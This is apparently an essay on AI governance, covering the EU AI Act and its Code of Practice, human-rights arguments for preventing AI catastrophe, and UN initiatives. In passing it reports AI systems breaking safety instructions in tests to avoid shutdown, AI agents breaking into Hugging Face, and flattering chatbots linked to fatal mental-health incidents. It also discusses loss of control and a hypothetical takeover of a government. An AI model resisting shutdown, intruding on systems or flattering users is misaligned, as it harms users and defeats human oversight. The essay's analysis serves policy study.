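The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, basing it on the EU's system for goods such as lifts and toys, in which a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the detailed rules that European standards bodies write. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) sets out the Act's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans unacceptable-risk uses and applies most of its requirements to high-risk ones.

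The Commission also wanted to protect fundamental rights, the EU's name for the human rights in its own Charter. Its list of high-risk uses therefore included recruitment, credit scoring, welfare, policing and border control. Product safety law was an awkward way to protect these rights because it is about whether a product is fit to sell, whereas human rights lawyers ask whether somebody has been wronged. The 2021 proposal gave the people affected no way to complain. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and, for some decisions made with high-risk systems, ask for an explanation.

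### How general-purpose models came in

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which a general-purpose language model does not have. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among governments, proposed wording that would have left such systems largely outside the Act. The Future of Life Institute campaigned to include them. France proposed requirements for them in spring 2022, and governments agreed on a version of these requirements that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

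Critics of the institute wanted the same thing. In April 2023, researchers including Timnit Gebru and the leaders of the AI Now Institute argued that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, because many harms begin with the data and training. That month, members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the Act answered the pause letter with a letter of their own. They shared some of its concerns, distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements and promised rules for very powerful AI.

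The main resistance came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for models, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. In December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, negotiators agreed to put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". The term already appeared in the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

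### The two halves side by side

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. They cover social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the indiscriminate scraping of face images to build recognition databases. Police may not use live face recognition in public, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. These bans work much like side constraints, since a company cannot defend a banned use by showing that it is profitable or popular. The Act has no similar ban on models that are too dangerous.

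Article 27 covers high-risk uses that remain legal. Before a public body first uses such a system, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The same rule applies to private firms that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health cover. A welfare agency, for example, would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this may affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain how officials will supervise the system and what the agency will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The agency must then notify a national authority of the results, but Article 27 sets no rule for what the agency must do if the risk is too high.

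Articles 51 and 55 apply to the company that built the model. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

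| | Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Systemic risk duties (Articles 51 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A particular high-risk use | The capabilities or impact of the model |
| Who must act | The organisation using the system | The developer |
| What it must look for | Specific harm to the groups affected | Large-scale risks across the EU |
| Who supervises | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

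### A definition that both sides could quote

The two halves overlap in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk to cover serious harm to people's health, safety and security, to their fundamental rights and to society in general. A company that assessed only the risks of bioweapons and of losing control of its models would therefore seem to have left out some of the risks it was supposed to assess.

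But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Engineering a pathogen plainly meets this requirement, because a weak model would be of little help, but discrimination may not, because a simple scoring program can discriminate too, as the judges in the SyRI case feared. The definition doesn't settle whether its reference to fundamental rights or its reference to capabilities counts for more, and the legislators left much of that decision to a code of practice.

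### From six risks to four

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part in the process. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

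The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists six systemic risks named in the code's first draft, from November 2024. By the third draft there were four.

| Draft | Risks every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the compulsory list |
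| December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight" | On the compulsory list, if large-scale and illegal |
| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | For "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four | Every signatory must consider it, but may then rule it out |

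The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, still committed signatories to treating large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, although Torchio and Goodgeri write that it had already made this optional. The draft explained that discrimination could become systemic if many companies build products on one biased model, because the bias may spread to all of them. It already placed privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent in a weaker category of risks that signatories only had to consider.

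*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) then moved discrimination into a similar category with a weaker name. The draft was inconsistent about whether companies had to consider the risks in this category. Under one measure, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. An explanatory note, however, referred to risks that companies "may choose" to assess.

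### The quarrel over the third draft

Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act thought the draft made rights optional. They included Brando Benifei, who led for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who led for the governments under Spain's presidency. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that "this was never the intention" of the political agreement. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the Act covers with which risks developers must assess. In their view, a model is covered because of its capabilities or reach, and its developer must then assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

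The Act's preamble and stated purpose favour the negotiators, who knew what they had meant to agree. The preamble mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" among possible systemic risks. But the drafters had the better reading of Article 3(65). When the negotiators quoted its definition of systemic risk, they left out the words about high-impact capabilities, which describe the risk itself as well as the model.

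Soon afterwards, civil society groups including ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights wrote to Virkkunen. Their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), answered three arguments for the shorter list.

The drafters had argued that the EU's data protection law, its laws on online platforms and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems dealt better with the risks they had removed. The signatories replied that the Act makes developers assess systemic risks regardless of others' duties, and that some threats to rights come from how a company trains a model. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by CDT, a digital rights group that also signed the letter, argued that existing laws did not cover these risks at the level of the model.

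The drafters had a point, since a welfare agency knows far more than a distant developer about who its claimants are and how a wrong decision would harm them. But their argument would also justify removing cyberattacks and biological weapons from the list, because criminal law already covers both, and nobody suggested doing that.

According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories found that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Companies had written those frameworks largely to deal with catastrophic risk, so a code based on them was likely to have the same priorities.

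The remaining argument was that discrimination is not specific to highly capable models. CDT had evidence against this from research on African American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability and passes even the drafters' test. Some other rights risks would still fail it, such as leaks of private data, which a crude program can also cause.

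*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, contrasted harms that were "already happening today" with "long-term existential risks". This repeated the complaint from Bletchley, but the sides had become less clear. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which campaign for strict rules on frontier models, had signed *Civil society's urgent warning*. They evidently did not think that restoring discrimination to the list would weaken the rules on bioweapons.

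Other critics thought even the four remaining risks were the wrong ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that work on the listed risks would leave fewer resources for risks "more grounded in recent evidence". It added in its comments on the third draft that the list would shut out smaller developers. Its point about evidence looks weaker now, at least for cyber offence, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

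### What the final Code requires

The final text of July 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly met the critics' demands. The four risks stayed compulsory. A signatory must also list the other risks its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and sexual images made without consent. It then decides which of the listed risks count as systemic. One of the three essential conditions is that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities".

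Suppose a developer learns that its general-purpose model rates benefit claims from migrants as more suspicious than identical claims from citizens. The developer has to put discrimination on its list of risks. It might then conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because older and weaker models show the same bias, and assess it no further. If the developer finds that the bias gets worse as its models improve, the risk may qualify. The developer would then have to work out how the harm could happen, test for it, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

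Even then, the Code treats the two kinds of risk differently. For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of danger based mainly on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This exception is sensible, since nobody has a natural scale for discrimination with steps like the one from helping an expert with a pathogen to helping a novice. But it also gives companies more freedom in how they judge risks to rights.

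Under the Code, but not Article 27, a company that cannot show that a model's systemic risks are acceptable must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, with a safety margin it considers appropriate.

Harmful manipulation is the one compulsory risk that a human rights lawyer and a catastrophic risk researcher might describe in similar terms. The Code defines it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and warns that this could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. This concern is similar to one David Kaye raised in 2018, when he asked whether a hidden system that shapes opinions violates freedom of thought.

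The drafters kept their reading of the definition. In a statement published with the final text, they said that the definition was mainly about risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and asked the Commission to enforce the duties on that basis. They had assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

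In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, called the final version of the code more balanced than the drafts but still thought that business interests had come first. Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the external evaluations the code requires. They regretted that the drafters had dropped protection for whistleblowers and that the AI Office would receive full reports only when a model was released, which might be too late to prevent harm.

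### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and find another way to show that it does.

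The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

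The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response.

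The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or between two and three per company if the rules cover 15 companies. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

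Gao also describes a new complaint tool, through which anyone can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's sole authority. This gives the public a small role in the catastrophic-risk half of the Act. It is much less than a remedy, because a complaint may start an investigation but does not entitle the complainant to compensation.

In a November 2026 letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety group CeSIA, joined by Stuart Russell and other researchers, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules on frontier models in full. They warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked for the means to check those claims.

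### What the omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those rules now have new start dates (Leaseurope, 2026).

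| Duty | Original start | Start after the omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including the rights impact assessment | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Systemic risk duties | August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

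The delays almost entirely affect the rules that protect rights in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, where human rights lawyers have most of their documented cases. They also affect some ordinary safety rules, such as those for AI in machinery, but not the duties concerning bioweapons and loss of control.

The difference in timing has practical explanations and does not show that legislators put catastrophe before rights. Companies could not easily comply with the high-risk rules without harmonised standards, which were late, while developers of frontier models already had the Code to follow. The high-risk rules also affect many businesses and public bodies across Europe, so governments had more reason to give them extra time than to give it to a handful of mostly American companies. National governments were also behind. According to Gao, only eight member states had told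 the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact, a step due the previous August.

The delay weakens the drafters' case for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list. In March 2025 they said that other laws, including the Act's own rules for high-risk systems, would deal with it better. Most of those high-risk rules will now take effect more than two years after the Code was published.

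Human rights groups also gained something from the omnibus, which added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The third draft of the Code had left these harms for "potential consideration", so here the legislators went further than the groups had asked the drafters to. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

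Uuk reports that the AI Office, with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency, has drafted a template that organisations will have to use for the postponed assessments once it is final, and that it is taking comments until 15 January 2027. A welfare agency that starts using a model before December 2027 does not yet have to fill one in. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A claimant who loses her benefit in the meantime would have to rely on data protection law and the right to private life.

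## Whether the right to life obliges states to prevent AI catastrophe

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that the right to life already obliges states to protect humanity from extinction. This duty would not require a new treaty because it rests on older law. The Council of Europe's treaty, the EU's AI Act and California's law all regulate AI, but none of them makes protection from extinction a human right.

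The article starts from the rule that states must protect people's lives against foreseeable threats, whoever or whatever causes them. Many AI experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity. They disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero. Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible damage. The article concludes that states must regulate AI now, but it does not say what the rules should contain.

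A practical advantage of the argument is that several courts and committees already hear human rights complaints, while it may be hard to find an international court that can hear a complaint about precaution alone. Climate campaigners have used these bodies, and Druzin and colleagues think people worried about AI could do the same.

### What the right to life already covers

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets this to mean that states must pass appropriate laws against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. A state can be in breach even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues point out that the European Court of Human Rights has also applied the duty to natural disasters. A government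 could not excuse itself by saying that a machine had acted without human direction.

The committee has dealt with catastrophic risk before. In 1984, in a text reproduced in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comments and Recommendations*, it counted nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". The 2018 comment replaced that text. It does not discuss general-purpose AI, but several passages would apply to particular dangers:

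| Danger | What General comment No. 36 asks of states |
|---|---|
| A model helps terrorists make a biological weapon | They "must take all necessary measures" to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to private groups |
| AI agents shut down hospitals or power grids | They "should" have contingency plans for massive cyberattacks |
| An army builds autonomous weapons | They "should not" develop and operate weapons that lack human compassion and judgment until someone has established that using them is lawful |
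| An AI system escapes human control | Nothing specific, only the general duty concerning reasonably foreseeable threats |

The wording is strongest on misuse. A government would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures if it let a company sell a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Loss of control, the danger Druzin and colleagues mainly write about, falls under the general duty, which requires only reasonable measures that do not place "disproportionate burdens" on the state.

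The committee's comments carry weight, but they are interpretations and do not bind states as a treaty does. The five officially recognised nuclear powers all kept their weapons after 1984. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and China has signed it without ratifying. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary international law, which binds every state. This is a good answer for the right itself, but it is much less certain that custom includes all the detailed duties the committee has derived from it.

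### A gunman and a rubbish tip

The hardest precedent for the argument is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot the boy and killed his father in March 1988. The family argued that the police had ignored a year of warnings. The court held that the police fail in their duty if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and do not take reasonable steps to prevent it. It found no violation of the right to life, because the police could not have been expected to see that the family's lives were in danger.

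The risk of human extinction from AI would almost certainly fail this test, since nobody can say which system would cause it or when. Druzin and colleagues call the test restrictive and argue that the law has since moved on, but the judgment itself offers a better answer. The "real and immediate" test applies when the police must step in to protect a particular person from a criminal. The judges separately described a "primary duty" to have laws and institutions that protect life in general, and did not make it depend on an immediate threat.

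The European Court of Human Rights relied on the general duty to decide a case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1993 methane exploded at the tip and killed 39 people living in a slum beside it, according to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. An expert report had warned of serious risks two years earlier. The government argued that local councils had disputed the report and that the danger had not been immediate, but it lost. The court's judgment, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, requires states to regulate dangerous activities, "whether public or not". The rules must cover how an activity is licensed, set up, operated, secured and supervised, and the public has a right to information about the danger.

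Applied to frontier models, this reasoning would support much of what AI safety campaigners want. But the experts in Istanbul had described a known hazard at a particular site, where an inspector could have measured the gas, whereas the escape of a superintelligent machine from human control is a prediction about something nobody has yet built. A court would probably find it easier to call a model dangerous if tests had shown that it could help make a pathogen.

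### Foreseeable or merely possible

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey to show that the threat is serious. Over a third of the researchers surveyed thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues add that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but they seem to have combined two surveys of different people. They also rely on the general agreement that the risk is not zero. That agreement is too weak to establish a duty, because hardly any risk is zero, and the judges in Osman said that not every claimed risk to life obliges the authorities to act.

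Governments themselves provided better evidence in the Bletchley Declaration, where they accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction. They could hardly claim later that they had no warning of catastrophic harm.

A low probability of AI catastrophe would not by itself rule out a state's duty to prevent it. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1% over a century, or about one in 100,000 each year. In a country of ten million people, that is an expected 100 deaths a year, and states regulate many dangers that kill fewer. But nobody can show that 0.1% is the right figure, which makes the duty harder to establish.

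The threat also does not have to be close. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to islanders in 10 to 15 years. They do not mention that the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could also argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence. But Druzin and colleagues report that many experts expect AI with general human-level abilities within a decade, and they argue that people may get only one chance to keep control of it. Governments also could not protect people from a hostile superintelligence by relocating them, as Australia can with the islanders.

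### Precaution outside environmental law

If extinction from AI is reasonably foreseeable, the right to life already requires states to take reasonable measures against it, and the precautionary principle adds little. The argument that states have this duty depends on the precautionary principle, its most disputed step, only if extinction is not reasonably foreseeable.

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law. They cite treaties on climate, chemicals and biotechnology, and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court relied on the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial hazard properly. In their footnotes, they acknowledge opposing views, including a World Trade Organization panel's 2006 finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law,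 and a legal scholar's view that it applies only to the environment. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions the precautionary approach once in its 2018 comment, in a paragraph on the environment, and asks states only to "pay due regard" to it.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, strengthened the analogy in July 2025 with a climate change advisory opinion that the article does not discuss. The judges said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies, and they treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires. But they were applying environmental law to a danger on which scientists broadly agree, whereas Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

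They also want developers to have to prove their products are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information. The moratoriums Michelle Bachelet called for had a similar logic. But the article admits that this version of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and in a 2010 judgment on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof.

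Precaution can also count against regulation. If AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, delaying it would lead to the deaths of some patients, who have a right to life too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that a strong precautionary principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He does, but he also wants regulators to choose the cheapest measures that work, which would normally mean trying safety testing, security rules and incident reporting before a ban.

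Some governments could say that they have already acted to prevent AI catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and California's law covers models that evade control, although Druzin and colleagues write that existing rules do not address AI as an existential threat. Current human rights law seems to support, at most, a duty to study the danger, supervise the riskiest development and inform the public. A duty to stop building frontier models would need much stronger evidence or a new treaty.

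### Who could bring the case

The closest model for a lawsuit is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court found that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a quantified limit on national emissions. The court gave governments little latitude over whether to fight climate change but a lot over how they do it.

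The four women did not count as victims because, according to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #1/2024* (2024), they had not shown that their own situation put them in "real and imminent" danger. But the association could sue on its members' behalf. The judges wanted to protect people effectively without allowing an *actio popularis*, a case that anyone can bring in the public interest.

A lawsuit about extinction would look very much like an *actio popularis*, because the danger threatens everybody and it is hard for anyone to show that she is more at risk than her neighbours. An association might still succeed, but the judges designed that route for the special features of climate change and might refuse to extend it to AI. The right to life is easier to enforce after a smaller disaster, when surviving relatives can bring complaints before working courts. Druzin and colleagues note that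 states would then have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible.

Borders are another obstacle, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China and most of their potential victims live elsewhere. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on lives abroad. Northeastern University's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably widens the usual test, under which a state must control the person whose right is at issue. The European Court is stricter, and on the day of the Swiss judgment it rejected a climate case by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. Someone in Kenya who fears harm from a Californian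 laboratory can therefore cite the Committee's position but has no obvious court in which to bring a claim.

The causal link is also weaker than in climate cases. The European Court did not require proof that Swiss action alone would have prevented the harm, and it did not accept other countries' emissions as an excuse. This makes sense for carbon, since every tonne avoided slightly reduces warming. But a Swiss ban on frontier models would not prevent a catastrophe if a laboratory elsewhere built the model that escaped human control. Druzin and colleagues also derive a duty to cooperate from the law of the sea, and for most countries that duty would probably matter more than domestic rules.

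Even a court victory might change little, and an AI company can release several new models before a state complies. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the judges told Switzerland to meet its obligations, left the choice of measures to the government and awarded the association €80,000 in costs. The Committee of Ministers later found that Switzerland had still not done enough and asked for another report in 2026.

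### Whether people not yet born have rights

A legal claim about extinction can rest solely on the rights of people now alive. The expected-value argument for reducing existential risk depends more on future people, who make up nearly all the lives at stake in it.

Human rights treaties do not specify whether people not yet born have rights now. General comment No. 36 describes climate change as a threat to the right to life of present and future generations, but this may only mean that future people will have the right once they exist. In the Swiss case, the European Court stressed that generations should share the burden of climate change fairly, but also said that states owe their Convention obligations to people currently alive.

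The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations say that future generations hold human rights. A group of legal and human rights experts adopted them in February 2023. The principles' main legal argument is that no human rights treaty limits rights to people living today. Courts may find this argument persuasive, but no government negotiated or ratified the principles, so their authority rests on the experts' reputation and the quality of their reasoning.

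Even a court that accepted the Maastricht Principles would find them hard to apply to extinction. The principles define future generations as people who do not exist yet but will. A woman born in 2150 into a poisoned world could say that people today had violated her rights. But if humanity dies out in 2050, she will never be born, and it is hard to say whose rights that violates. The principles would help more if people survived under a permanent AI dictatorship, because their descendants would exist but would not be free.

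### Rights as limits on what a machine may do

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to build respect for human rights into AI systems themselves, and cite an earlier proposal for doing so, Bajgar and Horenovsky's *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022). Ondrej Bajgar came from the catastrophic risk side and worked at Oxford, partly at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Jan Horenovsky came from the legal side and worked at Charles University's law faculty in Prague.

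A negative right protects people from interference, such as being killed or robbed, while a positive right entitles them to something, such as an education. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave positive rights to the state. Under their proposal, an AI system could pursue whatever goal its owner gave it, but it would have to discard any plan that violated somebody's negative rights. The proposal would begin with rights that nearly everyone accepts, such as life and the protection of property. This approach resembles the side constraints that Loi and colleagues recommended to longtermists.

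To make this precise, states would agree on a convention listing the rights and set up a body to judge disputed cases. An AI system's behaviour would comply only if the body would rule that it did. Developers would use past decisions to train their systems to predict the body's rulings, so that a system could reject a harmful plan before carrying it out. The body would decide only a small minority of cases. Unlike current human rights law, the scheme would place duties mainly on AI developers.

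Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about long-term ones could agree on such rules for different reasons. A human rights lawyer would recognise the rights, and a safety researcher would welcome a general limit on what a system may do. The campaign against autonomous weapons suggests that this kind of agreement is possible.

The scheme is hard to apply to risk because nearly every action has some chance of killing somebody. A system that runs a delivery company could never send out a van if it had to avoid all danger to life, so somebody would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. That decision would bring back the argument over probabilities that a fixed limit was supposed to avoid.

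Predicting rulings also works best where there are many past cases, and there are none about a machine taking over a country. A capable system might find plans that the predictor wrongly approves. If the predictor misses one harmful plan in a million, a system that considers a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand it is allowed to carry out. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe their proposal as a partial contribution without concrete technical solutions. They assume that future systems will be good at foreseeing the effects of their actions, and they leave out military uses.

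Even a perfect predictor would not prevent every harm. The cleaner who lost her housing benefit might not be protected, because a benefit looks like a positive right unless the judges treat it as her property. A system that gradually took over a government without killing or robbing anyone would also comply, at least while the list of rights covered little more than life and property.

Druzin and colleagues doubt that engineers can reliably build such limits into advanced AI. They argue that if engineers can't, states will have to ask whether continuing to develop the technology is compatible with the right to life.

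## The United Nations and the call for red lines

People who fear an AI catastrophe would have a hard time in court, but they have found it easier to be heard at the United Nations. Between 2024 and 2026, UN member states passed general resolutions on AI, appointed a panel of scientists and held the first UN meeting devoted to governing the technology. UN human rights officials had already been working on AI for years. The human rights and catastrophic risk accounts of AI harm increasingly appeared in the same documents, and in September 2026 the High Commissioner for Human Rights included both in one speech.

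### Two resolutions, a report and a compact

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, warning that badly designed or misused AI could lead to discrimination, invade privacy, spread false information and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They briefly mentioned accidents and malicious actors but otherwise kept to the rights-based account.

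China followed in July 2024 with a resolution that more than 140 countries co-sponsored, including the United States. It is mostly about helping poorer countries train people, obtain computing power and build their own AI. Its sponsors also wanted a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which reads like a complaint about American export controls on chips. Many governments worry about being left behind, and neither the human rights account nor the catastrophic risk account describes that harm very well. It isn't a sudden disaster, and it is hard to say which state has violated whose rights, although lawyers can point to everyone's right to share in the benefits of science.

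In September 2024, the United Nations published *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed. The members wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully, and that its development concentrates power and wealth. They saw little point in trying to list every risk and preferred to ask who was vulnerable, as a human rights lawyer would at the start. They also considered an international agency with powers to verify and enforce, an idea popular with catastrophic risk researchers. They decided against it for the time being but wrote that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

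The Advisory Body also recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments agreed to create both that month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future.

| Text or body | Main harms named | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, accidents and misuse | Excluded |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | Unequal access to AI | Excluded |
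| Advisory Body's report, September 2024 | Bias, surveillance, concentrated power, systems nobody fully controls | Mentioned as a risk to peace and security |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Unequal access, online abuse, unlawful surveillance | Left to the Pact, in which states agreed to keep assessing the risks |
| Scientific panel and dialogue, created in August 2025 | Nearly all of the above, and loss of control | Excluded |

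Leaving out the armed forces probably made agreement easier, but it excluded concerns central to both accounts. A diplomat worried about AI in the command of nuclear weapons has to raise the subject elsewhere, as does a lawyer with evidence that an army's software chose the wrong targets. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons cover only some of these concerns.

### The panel and the dialogue

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom. The United Nations published the panel's first findings on 1 July 2026 as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

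Most of the harms the panel describes as already happening are familiar to human rights groups. They include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and fake sexual images, which mainly hurt women and children. The panel also links chatbots that flatter users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, some fatal. It then warns of future catastrophes, since novices might use AI for attacks involving biotechnology or financial manipulation, and nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

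The panel's evidence does not fit the division this order suggests, with rights violations in the present and catastrophes in the future. AI systems have already broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Authoritarian rule made possible by a few firms' or countries' control of AI, one of the gravest threats to human rights that the panel mentions, has yet to happen.

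The panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late by the time they have it. Catastrophic risk researchers have long said this about loss of control. The panel criticizes the tools on both sides. It counts dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, whose effects are rarely measured, and calls the methods for evaluating models underdeveloped.

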